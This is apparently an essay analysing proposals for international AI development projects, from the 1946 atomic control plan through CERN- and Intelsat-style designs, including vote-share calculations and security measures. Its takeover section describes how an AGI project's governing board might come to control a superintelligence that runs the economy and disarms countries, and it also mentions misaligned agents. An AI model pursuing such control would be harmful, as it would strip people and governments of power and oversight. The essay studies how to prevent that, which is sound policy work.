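Reason adds that governments are bad at predicting which companies will last. Politicians once treated Facebook's dominance as permanent, but teenagers later left the site. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook could not use its lead to build a better version of its product every few months, as a company with automated AI research might. Reason also denies that the public owns a share of AI merely because the models learned from its books, songs and code. That may be right, but people also have a claim based on the risk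 AI exposes them to, as Bostrom and colleagues argue, and that claim does not depend on who wrote the training data.

Dolan warns that state ownership could deter private investors, bring politics into the companies' decisions and leave taxpayers with losses. But the government's $10 billion investment in Intel has grown to $50 billion since August 2025, though one company's success in a boom is weak evidence against these risks.

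Success would also create a conflict of interest. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the bill would pay the public more when AI companies grow. If a long pause cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by a tenth, the loss would equal about $2,000 per American, and the commission would have to defend it to the politicians who chose its members.

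## An international laboratory run by governments

The main attraction of building superintelligence in an international laboratory instead of a national one is that a rival has little reason to sabotage a project it partly owns. This works only if the rivals join. In 1946 governments negotiated over a similar plan for nuclear energy but failed to agree.

### The plan of 1946

The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Its government asked a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior official in the State Department, how the world might control atomic energy. A board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, worked out most of the answer. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was on the board.

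The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, argued that inspection alone would fail because the same mines, reactors and enrichment plants can supply both power stations and bombs. Inspectors in a national plant would have to notice small diversions of material and guess what the owner intended. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous stage of the work. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors. Inspection would become much easier, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would gain little advantage over the others.

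In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations. He added penalties for violations and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out methods of control. He also proposed keeping the veto.

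Each order favoured the country that proposed it. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its advantage with no way to check on the Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

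*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises scholars' explanations for this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the developing Cold War, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China would have the same complaint about any AI laboratory that let the United States keep its lead until inspections worked.

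### Do nuclear comparisons mislead?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many other writers think such lessons are unsound because AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one. Software is also hard to detect, companies do most of the work on AI, experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and the technology changes quickly.

For an international laboratory, the most important difference between 1946 and today may be the role of companies. In 1946 the most important facilities belonged to one government, which could offer to hand them over. Today an international authority would have to take frontier AI from companies whose shareholders have paid hundreds of billions of dollars for it. Another serious difference is that a country could copy model weights and leave the originals in place, whereas uranium stolen from the authority would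 have been missing from its store.

AI hardware, however, is easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each item on the main nuclear export-control list has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This advantage will last only as long as frontier AI needs enormous numbers of advanced chips and China cannot make enough of its own.

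Hatz replies to the critics that even a loose comparison can be useful, because nuclear history supplies concepts, helps identify approaches that are likely to fail, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. The reply is convincing about likely failures, since the quarrel over whether control or disarmament should come first had little to do with the physics of uranium and could recur whenever one side is ahead and neither trusts the other. But the reply does not justify copying a nuclear institution, which requires showing that the same mechanism would work for AI. It also does not follow that governments would discuss international ownership again because they once did. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute governments' openness to the idea between 1944 and 1951 to the shock of the bomb and a sense of international crisis.

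### What CERN's rules would bring

Supporters of an AI laboratory now more often cite CERN, because it succeeded. A treaty that came into force in 1954 sets CERN's purposes. Each member state contributes according to its national income, sends two delegates to a council, and has one vote regardless of how much it pays. The council decides most questions by simple majority, needs two-thirds to appoint the director-general, and must be unanimous to admit a member. The treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available.

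The division of labour between council and director would suit an AI laboratory, since governments could decide when to build a larger system without managing the research. Growing in stages, as CERN did, would suit it too. Belfield points out that CERN's members paid for a series of increasingly large accelerators, so they could judge each one before committing to the next.

Open results would not suit a technology that a thief could use as a weapon or sell. Equal votes would be hard to keep if one country supplied most of the chips and money. CERN's members also pool their money because a giant accelerator is too expensive for most of them, and no company is trying to reach the same discoveries first. Belfield considers AI's military value a serious enough difference from CERN to make a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable".

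Wright, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, warns that the comparison with CERN can make people falsely believe they know how to build such an institution. The label "CERN for AI" has also become vague. The Simon Institute, a policy institute in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use it, according to a comment written with Anthropic's Claude under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Their aims include creating a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, testing models for safety, giving Europe more computing power, and building frontier models jointly.

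Chatham House, a British policy institute, discusses a "CERN for AI" as a way to coordinate research on safety. The European Commission's scientific advisers used the same name for a network that would give academics computing power and data. Science|Business' *Science advisors back call CERN AI aid research* reports criticism that the advisers' plan was too narrow and too spread out, and that it lacked a concrete budget. A government could support either proposal without agreeing to build superintelligence.

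### Four designs for a laboratory

Four proposals are specific enough to compare. The oldest is the consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. The most detailed is *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a European laboratory by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes a civilian project for many countries and companies. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies.

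| Design | Members | Who decides | Frontier work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Any country that joins the treaty | Not specified | Illegal above a compute threshold |
| European laboratory | European countries and close partners, such as Canada | A board of national representatives | Continues |
| Pooled civilian effort | A few countries and companies at first, eventually all countries | Different groups for different questions | Continues at first, but should fall behind |
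| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Mainly the American government | Gradually loses access to the newest chips |

The consortium comes closest to the 1946 plan. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would make cloud companies refuse training runs above a compute limit, and would cut off chips to countries that did not comply. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so everyone outside the consortium would have been limited to a twentieth of the compute used for a model that was already on sale. The consortium would lower the limit as algorithms improved.

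The consortium's researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would then increase capability slowly, stopping whenever they could not prove the next system safe. They could be stopped for a very long time, because nobody can yet prove that a large model is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs may be less capable. A monopoly could tolerate that loss, but it might put a company with competitors out of business.

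*Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal and also gives the consortium the task of preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI. The same body would then build the technology and help police its rivals. A separate inspectorate would be safer, because an organisation that wants to keep its monopoly has a reason to find violations elsewhere and overlook its own.

The European laboratory would not forbid anything. Its founders would be members of the EU and the European Economic Area, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could become partial members, with access to less sensitive work but no vote. The laboratory would run several research programmes at once in search of trustworthy general-purpose AI. An earlier report, *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, advised against trying to beat American companies by using the same methods. It argued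 that these companies were copying one another and so neglecting other approaches.

Brundage also wants to start with a small group but hopes every country will eventually join. The United States would lead at first, joined by its closest intelligence partners and by countries essential to making chips, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Brundage sees "a serious possibility" that both the United States and China would take part if the project were secure and open about its aims. Belfield would keep China out permanently and offer it information and inspections instead. Either design could reassure China somewhat, but only Brundage's could give it a share in the result, so that China would hurt its own interests by sabotaging the project.

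### Who would give the orders

Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rules for their consortium, although it would hold more power than any of the other projects. Whoever controlled its decisions would control all advanced AI. States would therefore have to agree on the rules before creating the monopoly, and they would probably argue over them for as long as they argued over the veto in 1946.

The European design is much more precise. Each member country would have one representative on the governing board, and the European Commission might have a seat to break ties. Votes could depend partly on each country's investment, and major decisions would need a supermajority. The board would choose the executive director and approve large increases in the scale of training. Two boards of independent experts would advise the governing board, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission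 and the other on the scaling and release of models. The executive director would run everything else.

Petropoulos and colleagues defend putting politicians on the main board, arguing that governments will try to influence such a laboratory anyway and that it is better for them to do so openly. They also want a plan for changing the rules as the technology advances. For example, if a model passed an agreed threshold, extra security checks or a new oversight body would follow automatically. This is a sensible way to avoid inventing rules during an emergency. But the expert boards can only advise, so a large enough majority of governments could ignore a warning if they thought waiting would make them fall behind their competitors.

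Brundage wants to keep development in one place but spread the power over it. Different decisions would need different majorities, and the most consequential would need the agreement of more groups. Governments and the public would help decide how the AI should behave and how much risk to accept. Brundage also notes that a member country with a secret project could vote to slow the laboratory down while its own project caught up. People chosen at random could make some of the decisions instead. They would have less reason to favour any country, though they would depend heavily on experts to explain the choice.

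Belfield considers several voting systems for the allied partnership but thinks the United States would reject any that might cause deadlock or let others outvote it. The US government would therefore make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could negotiate terms before joining, object later, and leave if unhappy. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners pay different amounts and receive different levels of access.

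The allies' right to leave would be worth less each year, because they would be helping to pay for data centres in the United States that they could not take home. The American government expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian missiles, although Turkey had helped to pay for the aircraft. Under Belfield's rules, allies could also lose access to the partnership's models as suddenly as they lost Fable 5, even after investing billions.

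Allies do have some power before they sign. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential for making advanced chips, and Belfield suggests the allies could threaten to use them for a project without the United States. But South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on American military protection, so the threat would not be very credible. Consultation would still help a little, because a president could not easily plan a surprise attack with the partnership's AI if officials in several other countries knew what the partnership was training.

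### Starting before everyone trusts each other

Brundage offers the most direct answer to the problem of 1946, because nobody would have to make a large concession first. One company might commit 1% of its computing power to the project, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Countries and companies could also sign commitments that took effect only when enough others had signed. At each step, a participant would lose little if the others broke their word. A leading laboratory's secrets are harder to share in steps than computing power, because a company cannot take back an idea after sharing it.

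The work would also proceed cautiously. The members would first build chips and data centres that even the most capable states could not break into. They would then test one another's models, pool their safety research and agree on the conditions for making AI more capable. They would finish these steps before combining their computing power and training systems far beyond human level. Finally, they would distribute the benefits, often through weaker versions of the models.

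The third step could greatly accelerate progress, as Brundage acknowledges, because no company now has most of the world's AI chips or knows all its rivals' methods. If its safety research failed, the project could slow down, but only while it stayed ahead of outsiders. So Brundage's plan is safer than a race only if the members complete the first two steps before they begin the third. Competitive pressure would make this harder, because companies would keep improving their own models in the meantime.

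Belfield divides the allied partnership into five phases:

1. **Agreement.** Governments settle the money, partners and location, and order the next generation of chips in advance because other buyers have already taken the current one.
2. **Pilot.** The partnership builds a cluster of chips and trains one frontier model, with safety tests before, during and after training. Users connect to the model remotely, or licensed organisations in each member country receive the weights under supervision, much as power stations receive fuel from an enrichment plant.
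3. **Growth.** If the pilot succeeds, members decide every year or two whether to buy newer chips and train a larger model.
4. **Absorption.** Chipmakers sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Companies join it or work with older chips.
5. **Agreements with adversaries.** Countries outside can inspect some of the work and learn when large training runs will happen, but they cannot join.

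The first three phases are realistic, because members can stop after any of them without having committed everything to the project. The fourth would turn the project from one developer among several into a near-monopoly. Belfield says that it would not require banning private training runs, but a government would still have to get chipmakers to turn away their largest customers, either by law or through a very expensive contract.

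Belfield also compares the partnership with a private and a national project on seven qualities, and ranks it first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that the design's benefits depend on feasibility, its weakest quality. Belfield expects that building such institutions could take years or decades. That pace may have been acceptable when Belfield wrote this in 2024, but there is much less time if Amodei is right in his warning about what misaligned agents might do within a year.

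The European design could start sooner. A new treaty organisation like CERN would take years to set up, so Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. It then had trouble hiring. According to the EU's auditors, it could recruit only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36, while the proposed laboratory would need 3,000.

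### What Europe can afford

Juijn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that such a laboratory would cost €31.5 billion over its first three years, with a range of €30–35 billion. It would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each of which combines two AI chips. The units would cost €13 billion, the connections between them €5 billion, and buildings, cooling and power equipment €6.5 billion. Staff would cost €4.5 billion, averaging €500,000 per person a year, and energy and other operations would cost €2.5 billion.

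The laboratory's budget would be €10.5 billion a year, more than three-quarters of the €13.6 billion or so that Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, spends annually on all fields together. Juijn and colleagues admit that taking this from the existing EU budget is unrealistic, and suggest joint borrowing or a mixture of European, national and private money. The EU borrowed over €700 billion during the pandemic, so it could raise the money if its members thought the matter urgent. It would have to keep raising it, because AI chips last only about four years.

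American companies plan to spend far more. In October, Fortune put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is about $740 billion, or $2 billion a day. The laboratory's three-year budget would cover roughly two and a half weeks of that spending.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because much of the companies' money goes to serving customers, and Amazon also builds warehouses. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already shown that the richest developer does not always win, and Kimi K3 has since strengthened their case. But Juijn and colleagues warn that a laboratory with too little money would produce inferior models that hardly anyone used. They chose 200,000 units to match the leading companies in 2026. Europe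 would now need a much larger budget to match them. With the smaller budget, the laboratory would have to focus on research that companies neglect.

Europe's efforts so far are smaller still. EuroHPC's "AI Factories" give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers. In 2024 EuroHPC's eight machines had about 32,000 AI chips in total, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million. In 2025 the Commission proposed public-private "gigafactories" (Hogan 2025, *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*). Experts welcomed them but doubted that they would be enough to make Europe a leader. These are computing centres for others to use, with no research mission of their own to govern.

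EFAI, the new seven-country laboratory, is closer to the proposal, but its promised computing time is equivalent to about 11,400 chips, only 3% of what Juijn and colleagues wanted. With that, it might make useful discoveries about safety, but it could not train a frontier model by current methods.

### Spies on the staff

An international laboratory would employ people from countries that spy on one another. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret, but it is a poor example, given what Soviet spies learned about it. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this spying that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the main ideas of an AI project would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

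The more people who see a project's most sensitive work, the more likely it is that at least one is a spy. If each employee independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being a successful spy, and 3,000 employees see that work, the chance of at least one spy is 1 − 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 95%. If only 300 see it, the chance falls to 26%. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, but the calculation helps explain why all four designs would restrict access in some way.

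Hausenloy and colleagues would open the ban on outside development to many countries while limiting access to the most advanced research to a few people. The consortium would isolate its computers from the internet, monitor its scientists' private lives and threaten them with prison for disclosing secrets. It might operate in a neutral country such as Singapore. Brundage would try dividing the secrets among teams so that a single leaker could reveal only some of them, but worries that this could make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

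In the allied partnership, American agencies would run security on American soil. Belfield writes that strict protection might require staff to work in small, windowless rooms without personal phones, answer questions about their finances and sex lives, and get permission before attending conferences abroad. Many of the best AI researchers would refuse to work under these conditions. Citizenship rules would not reliably substitute for these measures. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen, and several other spies in the project were American.

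Most work at the European laboratory would be fairly open, while dangerous models would be protected at levels three to four on RAND's five-level security scale. That is probably too low if the laboratory succeeds. Level four should stop most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers, but only level five is meant to stop their top-priority operations, which would surely include stealing a frontier model. Juijn and colleagues expect that the standard may have to rise later, but a thief might already have copied the important models by then.

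Secrecy also weakens the political case for an international project, because a country whose citizens cannot enter the secure rooms has to trust those who can. The staff should therefore include some people from each major member, even if this makes the project somewhat less secure. They could report a secret training run or a plan to use the AI against their own country. Members might eventually use technology to share control more directly. Belfield describes chips that would begin a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, which would give each party a veto. These chips would not stop a government from copying a finished model.

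### A laboratory without a ban

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a new European laboratory would do little for safety. Unless the leading companies paused, the laboratory would remain two or three generations behind them, and they would have no reason to slow down. Merging the companies during a pause would help much more, but their chief executives are unlikely to agree. The post recommends seeking binding international limits first and an inspectorate later, arguing that enforcement is a greater obstacle than a lack of research.

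Supporters can answer that research still matters, because a limit on dangerous AI needs tests that work. A public laboratory could develop these tests without hiding the results from competitors. It could also train experts for governments, which now depend heavily on AI companies for advice. EFAI would be worth its modest cost even if it did only this. But a smaller institute could do much of this work, so the argument does not justify a laboratory that builds its own frontier models.

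Building such models could even make matters worse. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a capability gap of 0.2 between the top two teams and an enmity of 0.5 gave a 60% risk of disaster. If those teams had capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, adding a European laboratory at 0.5 would not change the risk. But if the laboratory reached 0.8, it would become the second most capable team, which would halve the gap and raise the risk to 80%.

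The laboratory would give the leader no reason to hurry if everyone believed that it would never reduce its precautions to win. Governments could write such a rule into the founding treaty, but the European proposal gives rivals reason to doubt it. The laboratory is also supposed to make Europe's economy more competitive, and ministers who had spent €30 billion on it would want products to sell.

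## A consortium of states that vote by investment

Belfield's allied partnership leaves nearly all decisions to the United States, because Belfield doubts that the United States would accept anything else. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks it might give up a little more control. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes a consortium in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes but need the support of some of its allies for the most important decisions. The countries that invested in the project would own it and share its profits. He bases the consortium on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built the first global network of communications satellites.

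### The satellite consortium of 1964

In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a satellite network with other countries. The United States was so far ahead in this technology that it could have built the network alone. But according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted a success in the space race that poorer countries would share, and it wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T, whose planned network would have served mainly rich countries.

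Governments began signing the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) on 20 August 1964. It gave each participant a quota of the estimated $200 million cost and the same percentage of the votes. The quotas followed expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them. Later members could hold at most 17% in total, and everyone else's quota shrank in proportion to make room for them. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or 50.6%. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but the treaty's figure must be right, since 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9% and cost the United States its majority.

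The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed 12.5 points more than the largest member held. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5, so the United States also needed at least one European country. But if the members could not agree within 60 days on certain early budgets, contracts or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay the United States on these questions but not stop it. No coalition could act against the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

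COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to make the satellites. The first went into orbit in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent.

### How the United States lost its majority

The first signatures on the interim agreement came only two years after the American law. The United States had negotiated with a small group of allies and promised them a permanent agreement later. Both sides expected the allies' technology to improve by then, which would strengthen their bargaining position. Governments hoped to have the permanent terms in force by 1970 but took until 1973, and the interim terms applied until then.

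The permanent agreement that established INTELSAT (1971) tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and capped each governor's share of the board's votes at 40%. Important decisions needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors but three, however few votes they had. On a board of 20, any 17 could therefore overrule the United States. COMSAT also lost its role as manager.

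Intelsat's monopoly lasted somewhat longer. The Soviet Union started a rival network in 1971, but it remained small. Serious competition came after President Reagan decided in 1984 that other satellite systems were in the American national interest. Private companies and undersea cables then took business from Intelsat, while competitors complained that it paid little tax and was immune from lawsuits (Hecker, *Telecommunications*, 2005). By 2000, Intelsat owned only 19 of more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit (Katkin, *Communication Breakdown*, 2005). Congress passed a law that year to make it privatise. Some of Intelsat's members also wanted this, because intergovernmental decisions were slow, but Satellite Today's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004) argued that the law let the United States impose its will on 145 other countries. Intelsat became a private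 company in 2001, four investors bought it for $5 billion in 2005, and the satellite operator SES has since absorbed it (SES, 2025).

This history supports part of MacAskill's plan. The United States was dominant, yet it shared control of a strategic technology when it did not have to, and later gave up its majority as promised. By then, however, it had the global network it wanted, so it gave up little by keeping the promise. The end of the monopoly is less encouraging, because the United States undermined Intelsat when a monopoly no longer suited American interests, even without a majority of the votes. A treaty that gave one project a monopoly on AGI would also depend on the strongest member's continued support.

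### How a project could become a government

An AGI project might gain the means to rule its members, which satellites never gave Intelsat. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, whether or not anyone planned it.

The people who build the first AGI have to decide whose instructions it will ultimately obey. If they can align it, the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then also control any systems the AGI built. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, those systems might run almost the entire economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a rival. Others would then regain power only if the board chose to give it back.

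MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its own government has an army and can watch the company or take it over. A national project has no government above it, although other countries could threaten it with war or refuse to supply chips. A consortium that included the chipmaking countries would be even harder to restrain, because it would have more military power, its own chip supply and fewer opponents.

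Bringing in allies therefore makes the project more likely to dominate the world but less likely to fall under the control of one person or country. MacAskill and Hadshar think this trade-off is worthwhile because if one member's government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Few outsiders could effectively oppose the project, so this check would depend on the voting rules giving the other members enough power.

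They also want fixed votes for each country, because if votes followed population, a country could take control after AGI by creating millions of digital citizens. They want the rules to be temporary, because people will design a better government once they have had more time to think and AI to help.

All of this depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts long enough and happens mostly inside one project. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the possibility of such an explosion makes a multilateral project more attractive, but they do not claim to know that it will happen.

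### The terms of the draft treaty

The plan's nine founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence in the "Five Eyes" alliance, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important for making chips. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares later. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, including experts. The project would continue from AGI to superintelligence.

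The consortium would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and would own the resulting models. Half its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to gain enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous points. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. The plan is a gamble because the larger runs would certainly speed up development at first, and the members might not agree to slow down later.

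Countries outside the consortium would be in good standing if they trained no model above a compute threshold without permission and did not attack members, including by hacking. They would receive:

- part of the profits,
- access to the models that the consortium made available, and the right to trade in products developed with AI,
- a fair share of resources that AI made newly valuable,
- a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty.

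Countries that broke these rules would lose all AI-related trade. The condition about hacking would be hard to apply, since the major powers routinely spy on one another's computers. If members applied it literally, China and Russia would probably fail it immediately.

The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's interim terms worked because everyone expected the allies to grow stronger. If control of the technology is settled in the first years after AGI, the allies would be weakest when they had to renegotiate. The draft also has no provision for failed talks. Amendments need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any change. The interim terms might then continue, as Intelsat's did for three years.

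### What others could still train

Member countries could train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP only if the consortium approved and its inspectors could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research to any meaningful degree.

The leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so one can only estimate which 2026 models exceed this limit. According to Belfield, the largest training runs in 2024 used about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That figure would now be 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> if it has tripled each year, or 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> if it has quadrupled. Another estimate, based on hardware, assumes that a current AI chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. At that rate, the 400,000 chips that Juijn and colleagues chose to match the leading companies in 2026 would reach the limit in about 29 days. The European laboratory EFAI, with 100 million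 chip-hours a year, would need almost three years. The limit would therefore probably apply to the leading companies' largest runs and hardly anyone else's.

The limit on the size of models that partners may train would soon need to fall as algorithms improved. The draft lets the consortium change the limit but does not list this among the decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could apparently set it alone by a simple majority.

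In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes giving an international project a monopoly only on large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce something else potentially catastrophic, such as an engineered pathogen. Automated research worries him most because it could start an intelligence explosion. He would allow other developers to do other training runs above the limit, and he criticises earlier proposals, including his own, for stopping useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

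Governments would meanwhile use grants, prizes and advance orders to encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change, for example by forecasting, analysing policies or finding agreements that benefit both sides. MacAskill thinks rivals would have less reason to race if they had access to such AI, and that companies would accept the monopoly more easily if they could still sell advanced products.

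A reader objected that it would be hard to say exactly which AIs can "meaningfully" do AI research. MacAskill had compared the rule to the law on fraud, which courts enforce although no statute can describe every kind of fraud in advance. The comparison works for a company that secretly trains an AI researcher. It is less helpful for coding agents, which companies sell to ordinary programmers and which AI engineers already use in their own research. Covering these agents would prohibit one of the industry's main products, but exempting them might permit much of what MacAskill fears. He also acknowledges that someone could train a permitted model further until it had forbidden abilities.

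### Counting the votes

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. The treaty reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes are allocated by ownership, except that companies and individuals cannot vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. These include choosing the contractor, limiting what the AI may be aligned to, deploying models, releasing weights, making amendments and enforcing the rules. The United States could block any of these alone, but it would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to pass one.

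The nine founders together have 67% of the vote, a third of a point more than they need to pass a proposal. The other countries have 33%, so they could not block a decision that the founders agreed on, and would affect the outcome only when the founders disagreed. If all the other countries opposed a proposal, almost any founder could defeat it by joining them.

These figures assume that countries buy all the shares for sale. If companies hold *x* points, the voting shares add up to only 100 − *x*, and the American share of the votes becomes

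52/(100 − *x*).

At *x* = 22 this reaches two-thirds, and the United States no longer needs anyone.

| Who owns the 23 points for sale | United States | Other founders | Countries in good standing | Countries that bought shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52% | 15% | 10% | 23% |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 16.9% | 11.3% | 13.0% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% | 0% |

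The bottom row could apply during the project's first months. The consortium would sell the 23 points in stages, so it might choose its contractor and decide what its AI should be loyal to before anyone had bought those points. Unless the rules counted unsold shares, the United States could make both decisions alone.

The 10% reserved for countries in good standing might carry no votes either. MacAskill restricts seats on the governing board to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If all 193 members of the United Nations were in good standing, India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the equity, and most countries would receive far less. None could get a seat without buying shares. If neither these countries nor the companies voted, the American share of the vote would be 52/67, or 78%. Intelsat avoided part of this problem by letting small members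 combine their quotas to share a seat, and the draft treaty could do the same.

MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, a rule the treaty text omits. With nine founders, a major decision would need the United States and at least five others, however the shares are distributed. If the other Five Eyes countries agreed, the United States would need only one of the four chipmaking countries. This rule would restrain the United States more than the weighted votes would, because it would still work if companies bought every share for sale.

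The treaty should therefore include it, and should measure two-thirds against all the equity, not only the voting part. If companies then held all 23%, the United States would still need 14.7 of the 25 points held by other countries. The other founders could together block the United States.

Even with these changes, the United States could veto any enforcement. If it secretly trained its own superintelligence, its partners would not have enough votes to punish it. A better rule would exclude the accused country from the vote. The founders could also physically restrain the United States by dividing the model weights among themselves and installing switches to shut down the data centres, though these measures might not work in a crisis.

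It is also unclear whether deployment, which is on the list of major decisions, includes using a new model inside the project to do AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion. The policy on when the project may scale up its models, which two-thirds of the votes would have to approve, could close this gap if it covered internal use.

### Who would want to join

In 1964 the United States needed other countries' goodwill to win a propaganda victory, their land for ground stations and their votes to secure radio frequencies. It now needs its allies' chipmaking technology. MacAskill argues that a consortium would also help it share costs and attract foreign researchers who would not work on a project meant to secure American dominance.

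Sharing costs is a weak reason for a consortium at the present scale. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Investors would also pay for the 10% that the consortium gives away. If they covered it in proportion to their own shares, the United States would pay $578 billion and the other eight founders $167 billion in total. The eight founders' contribution would equal less than three months of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026. Yet if the eight divided the $167 billion equally, New Zealand would owe $21 billion, about 8% of its annual output.

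MacAskill writes that allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival project, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. He suggests that they form a coalition before they approach the United States, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. Threats would carry more weight if many allies acted together, and MacAskill argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little. But a veto over the deployment of a superintelligence is not a small request to a government that wants to have one first. Pekingnology quotes the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as writing that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

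MacAskill thinks an agreement is more likely if American leaders believe an intelligence explosion is coming, because they would then be willing to give up more and other countries might carry out more extreme threats. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as important in the way electricity was. Advocates would therefore have to convince them of the danger first, and once convinced, those leaders might decide to build superintelligence alone.

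If they were convinced very late, there might be no time to form a consortium. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a different plan for that case, in which the United States would stop frontier development for a month once AI passed agreed thresholds and would invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very short, given that a few friendly governments took two years to agree on satellites.

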